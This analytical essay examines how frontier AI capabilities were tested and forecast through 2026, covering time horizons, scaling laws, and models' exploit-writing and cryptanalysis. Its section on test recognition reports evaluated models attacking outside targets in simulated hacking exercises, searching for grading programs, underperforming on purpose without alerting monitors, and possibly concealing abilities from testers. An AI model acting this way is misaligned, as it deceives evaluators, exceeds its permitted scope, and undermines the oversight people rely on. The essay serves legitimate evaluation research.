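*Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's ability describes only a test setup unless it says how the testers drew the ability out. This matters most when a model fails. A failure on a $10 budget shows roughly what an amateur with $10 would get, but very little about what a navy would get by spending a million dollars on one problem. Testers could reduce this uncertainty cheaply by publishing scores at several budgets. If scores level off as the budget grows, there is some reason to think that more money would not help, but there is none if they are still rising at the largest budget.

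### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments assume that a model treats a test like any other request, which was often untrue by late 2026. In December the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), about its pre-release testing of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

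OpenAI looks for cases where a model's written reasoning considers how it will be graded or monitored. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that evaluations where this happens "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals", meaning tests that the model saw during training. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception over three days, found signs that the model recognised an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

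Whether a model recognises a test affects evidence about its behaviour more directly than evidence about its ability. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, but recognising the test doesn't by itself give it the skill to break a cipher. Similarly, a driver may keep to the speed limit during a driving test and ignore it the next day, but if the driver parks neatly in a tight space, the examiner knows that the driver can park.

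Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it would be outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how far this explained the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test.

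Experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. The size of the effect in the newest models is less clear. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found awareness of a test connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about which way those choices went or how much they changed.

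OpenAI partly checked whether test recognition explained Astra's better behaviour by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. This suggests that test recognition in the written reasoning does not explain the improvement, but a model can also recognise a test without writing anything down. The UK institute found that Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six. Noticing that a task looks artificial is probably easier than solving those problems.

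Tests of ability can also mislead if a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that searches for the grading program, as some models Hobbhahn described did, might pass without having the skill. A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform when instructed to, without alerting monitors built to catch this, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model might conceal an ability even from testers who use reinforcement learning to draw it out. Recognition therefore mainly weakens the evidence from failed tests of ability, which was already weaker than the evidence from passed ones.

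### The ability was always on the list

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the ability in advance. Those who locked a model's mathematical ability knew what they had to recover and had problems with correct answers ready. FrontierML varied the budget but kept the same list of tasks. The experiments therefore measure errors in testing for a chosen ability and provide little evidence about capabilities that weren't listed.

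The 2025 auditing game came closest to an exception, because the testers did not know which abilities were missing. They did have a list of the tasks on which a model might be underperforming, but they still missed the hacking ability after training the model on other tasks. A longer list would have made their job harder, and they would have had no reason to test for hacking if it had not been on the list.

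An unlisted capability also may not be hidden the way these abilities were, because nobody has trained the model to conceal it. It might appear the first time someone asks for it. For example, a model might be able to locate warships from commercial weather data with an ordinary prompt, no further training and only a few dollars of computing. Better elicitation would then not help evaluators find the ability until they thought to test for it.

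## Forecasts of AI capability compared with what happened

A forecast might give an earlier and broader warning than a test of an existing model. If abilities improve along steady trends, a developer could estimate how capable next year's model will be before anyone trains it, and prepare for abilities no current model has. Researchers have published enough numerical forecasts since 2021 to check how well forecasting works.

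### What forecasters extrapolate

The most regular trend is in prediction loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Around 2020 researchers found that loss falls predictably as developers use more computing for training. Formulas for this trend are called scaling laws, and a common one is L = E + kC⁻ᵃ, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, E is a floor that no model can get below, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from small models. Every tenfold increase in computing shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same fraction, so if one increase takes it from 1.00 to 0.80, the next takes it to 0.64. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

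Forecasters also extrapolate benchmark scores, because no one can tell from a model's loss whether it can break into a server. Extrapolation works best for scores in the middle of the range, because near 0% or 100% a model can improve a great deal while its score hardly changes.

METR's time horizon was meant to be easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve of the model's success against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon may spend only minutes on a task that would take a person eight hours, but it fails about half of such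 tasks. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assigns each model an ability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s, and treats the expected score as 1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d))). It then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch can then compare models that have very few benchmarks in common, but only by assuming that one number can describe a model's ability. Bova and colleagues likewise assumed that one number can describe how dangerous a model is.

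### The forecasting record

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted benchmark scores. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters' central prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. It did so by writing many answers to each problem and choosing the most common one. With a single answer it scored about 34%, so the forecast was far too low even without this method. The forecasters also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, though by much less, and overestimated progress at recognising deliberately distorted images.

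More recently, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that would be measured by December 2026. On January 14, the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and predicted 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of around 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra abandoned the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could still measure it.

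*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, the model, released in September, had already reached the top of Cotra's January range. At that doubling rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in September to about 85 by the end of December, so the March guess may prove slightly high. The comparison is rough because METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks in the meantime.

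Forecasts have also been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that models might reach eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but they had not. Horizons were doubling faster that year than in 2024, about every 135 days compared with 185, but without a very large jump.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
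| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| Fast-progress arguments that ryan_greenblatt recalled | Possibly 8-hour horizons by August 2025 | About 3 hours for GPT-5 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours by November |
| Understanding AI, spring 2026 | Week-long tasks in 2027 | Reached in 2026 |

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The four forecasts in the table are consistent with that, but they are forecasts that attracted attention and, like the famous military surprises, are not a random sample. The errors also differ in size. Steinhardt's forecasters were wrong by a factor of four within a year, while Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of less than two as of November.

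Horizons may also overstate what models achieve in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from the Epoch index with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models as of September 1, Naam inferred a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

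Some of this gap may come from the 80% requirement. If 15% of the tasks that staff give a model were impossible or hopelessly vague, the model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But other evidence also suggests that models are less useful at work than their test results imply. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the top two on Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for its own employees. So a forecaster could underestimate the next model's time horizon and still overestimate how useful that model would be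 in an office.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. This problem had already appeared with Opus 4.6. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Because so few tasks remained that the model never solved, the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range spans more than a year of progress.

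Longer tasks would help, but timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR often has to estimate human times for long tasks instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress is therefore easier to establish than the level reached, although a dangerous-capability threshold depends on the level.

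Equal multiples of human time may not be equal improvements in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Cotra doubts the measure will stay meaningful for very long tasks, because a year-long software project usually consists of many shorter tasks that different workers can do in parallel. If that holds for AI agents, a model that reliably finishes two-week tasks might manage projects of almost any length.

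Tasks that depend on judgement are also hard to measure, because no program can score them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Trends based on software tasks give little indication of how quickly these weaknesses will disappear.

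Models can score near zero on a new benchmark, which is the opposite problem to saturation. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and leading models scored under 1%. By September 3 GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the same setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

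Nobody could have extrapolated this score from the launch scores, because results so close to zero do not form a trend. The software around the model mattered more than the change of model. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the September model had already scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software, 37 points more than with the standard software. The two models differed by less than eight points when both used the standard software. A forecaster would have had to predict the software as well as the model.

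### A sudden fall in prediction loss

Loss avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on a pass mark or on how long tasks take humans. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, a year of progress at the slower rate raises the probability a model gives the correct next piece of text by about 2% on average, compared with about 17% at the faster rate.

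An extrapolation would not have predicted this acceleration. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the formula for loss predicts that loss will fall by less each year.

The fast decline has several possible explanations, which imply different futures. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once, which would make the jump largely a one-off. If AI had instead begun to speed up the research itself, the decline might continue at that pace. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI took the measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample was small. The data cover only a few months at one company, which is too little to show which explanation is right.

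The Epoch index showed no matching break. On December 5, METR suggested that the discrepancy could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

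Abilities can also jump when loss does not. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and uses it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but this leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Models learned to work through long problems during those years, and loss would have given almost no warning of it.

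### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored near zero, and scores rose sharply at that size.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that coarse scoring had created many of these jumps. An addition test that gives credit only for a perfect sum gives none for getting four digits out of five right. When they gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring methods, both of which give either full credit or none. The researchers also produced jumps in image-recognition models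 by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

The reply is useful to forecasters because partial credit may give them a curve to extrapolate before the first complete success. Partial credit is less useful for judging danger. A codebreaker who recovers most of a key may still be unable to read the message, and in that case the all-or-nothing score matters more. Scoring also may not explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scores. They found those values by studying existing models.

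Researchers have had some success at predicting particular abilities. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, although it said that other abilities remained hard to predict. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) built on the fact that further training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. They measured how much weaker the models could be with different amounts of this training, and could in some cases predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability without it. Such a prediction could give a developer useful notice before its next big training run, but the method requires examples of the task, so someone must already have thought to test for the ability.

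### Smooth progress with an abrupt effect

Smooth improvement can change what is practical quite suddenly. Suppose an attack on a computer network has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time, independently, completes the attack about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If its reliability per step rises to 95%, it completes the attack about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

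| Success per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A 15-point rise in the model's success rate on single steps, to 95%, would look modest on a graph, but in a shorter attack it would turn a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. In a 50-step attack, the model would still fail 92% of the time after the same rise. Most of the improvement would come as the single-step rate went from 95% to 99%, which would look nearly flat on the graph.

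The arithmetic also applies to the missile submarines that a country relies on for deterrence. If a rival has an 80% chance of locating each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it has an 11% chance of finding them all. If its chance of locating each one rises to 95%, its chance of finding them all rises to 60%. A government that would be deterred by 11% odds might be tempted to attack at 60%, though the submarines' owner could respond by building more of them or changing how they patrol.

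Assuming that steps succeed independently and that one failure ends the attempt is a simplification. If a model can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 80% to 96%, and the ten-step attack succeeds 66% of the time. Better checking software could therefore raise the attack's success rate slightly more than improving the model from 80% to 95% per step would, without any change to the model. A forecaster who knows the steps and measures each one can account for retries. But the steps are listed in a threat model, so a forecaster can't do this for an unlisted capability, which has no threat model.

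### A general rise in an unknown direction

Forecasts of AI capability work best for averages. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running thread begun in 2024, observes that the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 and was close to a straight line both before and after the change. But OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, so a forecast for the frontier as a whole would have been a poor guide to when a particular developer would pull ahead.

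Progress also differs between kinds of task. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that three accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not. Epoch suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. If so, abilities rise fastest where developers direct their training, and a rival or an army could learn something about future abilities from what a developer trains its models to do, though less about abilities that appear as a by-product.

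The loss data have the same limitation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's scale. Forecasters can make a separate index for a particular field, as Epoch has for cybersecurity, but they have to choose the field first. American attachés judged Japan's industrial strength correctly but missed its torpedo. Similarly, a forecaster in January 2026 could have known that models would handle much longer software tasks by December without being able to say whether they would first become dangerous at breaking ciphers, finding submarines or something nobody had thought to measure.

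## What testing of frontier models caught and missed in 2026

Two AI abilities that surfaced in 2026, exploit writing and cryptanalysis, set off large efforts to repair the internet's defences. Testers had been measuring for years how well models write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of mistakes in software. But no leading developer had listed cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, as a separate danger.

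### From two exploits to 181

To break into a computer through its software, an attacker must find a vulnerability (a mistake in a program that someone could abuse) and write an exploit that uses the mistake to take control of the program. Testers measure these two skills separately, partly because defenders who repair software mostly need the skill of finding vulnerabilities.

By late 2025 Anthropic's models were close to solving all of CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, so the company built a harder test around the Firefox browser. Anthropic then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unreported flaws in Firefox. The model found 22 in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. It was much worse at exploiting them, succeeding twice in several hundred attempts that cost about $4,000 in total.

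Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) covered the findings on March 6. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", which gave defenders the advantage, but said this gap was unlikely to last very long.

The gap lasted about a month, until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had produced 181 working exploits in the Firefox test and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a formal version of the test with 250 attempts. If the 181 successes came from that version, the success rate was about 72%.

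Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, so they are closer to one repeated success than to 181 separate ones. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. It could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage from a successful exploit, but in separate work Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that got past the sandboxes too.

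Removing the two flaws raised the score of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognised the two flaws as promising and wasted its effort on them. A model's score can therefore depend on whether testers leave in flaws that look promising but that the model fails to exploit.

The March test gave the right answer about Opus 4.6. Two successes in, say, 300 independent attempts would put the 95% upper bound on its success rate at about 2%. But that bound did not apply to the next model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of it since February 24, ten days before the Firefox findings came out, so anyone reassured by the March statement was relying on a test of a model that Anthropic had already surpassed. The company probably did not yet know how good the new model was at exploits, since the April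 report describes about a month of testing.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. This limits what we can infer about a model's abilities from its developer's training goals, though the result is not very mysterious because writing exploits is so similar to ordinary programming.

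Existing benchmarks could not show how large the improvement was, because Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic ran in each of ten attempts. (Anthropic also found that its grading had marked some successful answers as failures.) The researchers therefore tested models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

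### What the British tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, only six fewer, but never finished. The network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

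In April, Mythos Preview failed every attempt at a second simulation, which represented industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office systems in front of the equipment, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking the equipment itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the model, under the same name, had completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

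### How far ahead of the trend

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

AISI could not establish by how much, because its tasks were too easy. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and warns that the results understate what the models can do.

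Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The low end of Mythos Preview's interval is about the same as the central estimate for GPT-5.5, but Epoch considers the jump in exploit development clear.

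Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and that releasing GPT-5.5 had not led to disaster. Epoch traced the apparent tie to two flaws in the testing. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic later gave its partners. Other benchmarks were too close to saturation to distinguish the two models, and the gap became visible only on newer, harder ones.

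The main error about exploit development was a fairly mild misjudgement of how capable models had become. Developers and governments were already tracking the ability, and Anthropic had correctly predicted that it would improve, but they did not know when, and the trends suggested it would happen later than it did. Anthropic discovered the ability in testing and then gave the model only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

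According to the system card, Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require this restriction and had no threshold for cyberattack. People at the company decided to impose it anyway after seeing the test results. A developer under more commercial pressure might have released the model under the same policy.

### More flaws or more searching

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch's count of serious vulnerabilities reported across 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But some of that increase may have come from more searching, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. May's count was 3.6 times the baseline, and an older model could have reached it with 3.6 times as much searching if discoveries rose in proportion. Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws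 in source code that could settle the question.

Extra tokens explain the exploit results less well. AISI, for instance, gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same 100-million-token limit in a simulated attack on a company, and Mythos Preview got further.

Some of the strongest doubts about Mythos Preview came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a scan of curl with the model that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The project's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding problems than earlier AI tools.

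Those tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. The short list from Mythos Preview could therefore mean that the model was no better than its predecessors, or that they had left it little to find. Later searches make the second explanation less convincing. On August 24 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool also showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE found six more vulnerabilities within days. Fort was writing for AISLE, which sells a competing product, but the empty results come from Stenberg's own post. This is a clear case of capable tools finding no vulnerabilities in code that still had some.

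A later scan overreported vulnerabilities. In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 in curl at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs but not vulnerabilities. One report proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

These scans are a good reason to doubt a large improvement in how well AI tools find flaws, although they covered only curl, an exceptionally well-checked program. They hardly affect the evidence about exploits, because they didn't measure how well the tools exploit flaws.

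### Ciphers that had resisted experts

Mythos Preview had also found errors in cryptographic software, where programmers had implemented a sound method incorrectly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model could find weaknesses in the methods themselves. This is potentially much more serious, because a broken method affects every product that uses it rather than the single product affected by a programming error.

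The first result was a better attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK's designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. It had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with a researcher with a background in theoretical computer science who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

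For a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from nearly 600 years to less than five minutes. Nobody had put HAWK into use, and larger versions remain impractical to attack. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, which removes much of its appeal.

Candidates often fail in these competitions, which exist to expose weak designs. SIKE, for example, reached the fourth round of an earlier competition before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK result is remarkable mainly for how quickly and cheaply a general-purpose model produced it.

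The second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version that Anthropic studied scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds between 200 and 800 times as fast. The attack has no practical use, because the earlier work it builds on assumes that the attacker can have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

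Claude nearly did not attempt the AES problem. In the first runs it treated an improvement as impossible, writing that "there's nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher of its kind. If the researcher had stopped there, Anthropic's records would have shown that it had tested the model on AES and found nothing. The test would have missed the ability because Claude accepted the cipher's reputation, not because it lacked the ability or had been trained to hide it.

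Fixing this took no expertise in ciphers. The researcher told Claude that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible, and Claude rewrote its own working instructions so that it would search for new ideas. When it later drifted towards easy attacks or asked to switch to another cipher, short messages brought it back to the problem. It produced about a billion tokens in a week. This result also cost roughly $100,000, which is more than most evaluators would spend on a single question.

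Checking the AES result took longer than finding it. Anthropic could check the HAWK attack by running it, but nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. If a model produced ten such claims in a week, checking them would take the same two people most of a year. A developer could therefore have a model that had found an important weakness and not know whether the finding was correct.

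### A benchmark that arrived with the results

Anthropic and academic cryptographers published a test of this ability, *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), alongside the two results. It contains 191 tasks drawn from real cryptographic designs. Researchers already knew a practical attack on 49 of the designs but not on the other 142, so the benchmark also includes weakened versions. The model submits an attack as a program, and the benchmark runs it against a fresh secret to see whether it works.

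Five models each solved between 32 and 42 of the 49 tasks with known attacks. They also each broke between 6 and 12 of the other designs at full strength. Two models independently found a way to recover the secret key of SpoC, a former NIST candidate. The researchers believe nobody had reported this attack before.

Earlier tests of language models on ciphers mostly used toy ciphers, one of them broken since the nineteenth century, or puzzles with a planted weakness. These tests could not show whether a model would find a flaw that experts had missed.

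GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, scored lowest on the 49 known attacks, with 32. It may have remembered some from its training data, but Fluri and colleagues found in the transcripts that models had often reached a different attack or a variant of the published one. Some of this ability was therefore probably publicly available before anyone had measured it on real designs.

The benchmark also has gaps. It can check only attacks that are fast enough to run, so the seven-round AES result would have scored nothing. For many designs, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to help produce the weakened versions, which sometimes introduced accidental flaws that the tested models exploited. Matching the budget of the July results would also be expensive, since spending $100,000 on each of the 191 tasks would cost about $19 million for one model.

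### What the safety policies listed

None of the three leading American developers had listed cryptanalysis as a separate danger before July. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tracked cyberattacks as a risk category, which was broad enough to include codebreaking. Anthropic's April system card summarises the company's four threat models without mentioning hacking or ciphers.

Among the known cases of 2026, cryptanalysis therefore comes closest to being an unlisted capability. It is only a partial example, because academics had been testing easier versions of it and Anthropic's researchers thought to try harder ones. But they had no threshold or agreed plan for what to do if a model succeeded. In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness in a system that people were using.

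Testing revealed the ability some time after the model had acquired it. Anthropic's staff had used versions of Mythos Preview since February, and outside partners had access from April 7. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and the public on July 28, sixteen weeks after the partners got the model. The partners' terms limited them to cybersecurity work, but if one of them had tried the model on ciphers during that time, that partner might have discovered the ability first.

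### The warnings of December

The question Anthropic had raised in July became urgent within months. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. Two days later the National Security Agency, which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for older encryption to be replaced faster, starting immediately. Eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, US agencies also denied there was an "immediate and widespread threat".

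On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the attack announced on November 30. The newer standards rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, but now aimed to finish in the first half of 2027.

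The models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, and no one is known to have exploited the weaknesses, so this ability too was discovered in testing. The companies reasonably withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact timelines, because such details could help an attacker. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the models had the ability for a week or for half a year before anyone noticed.

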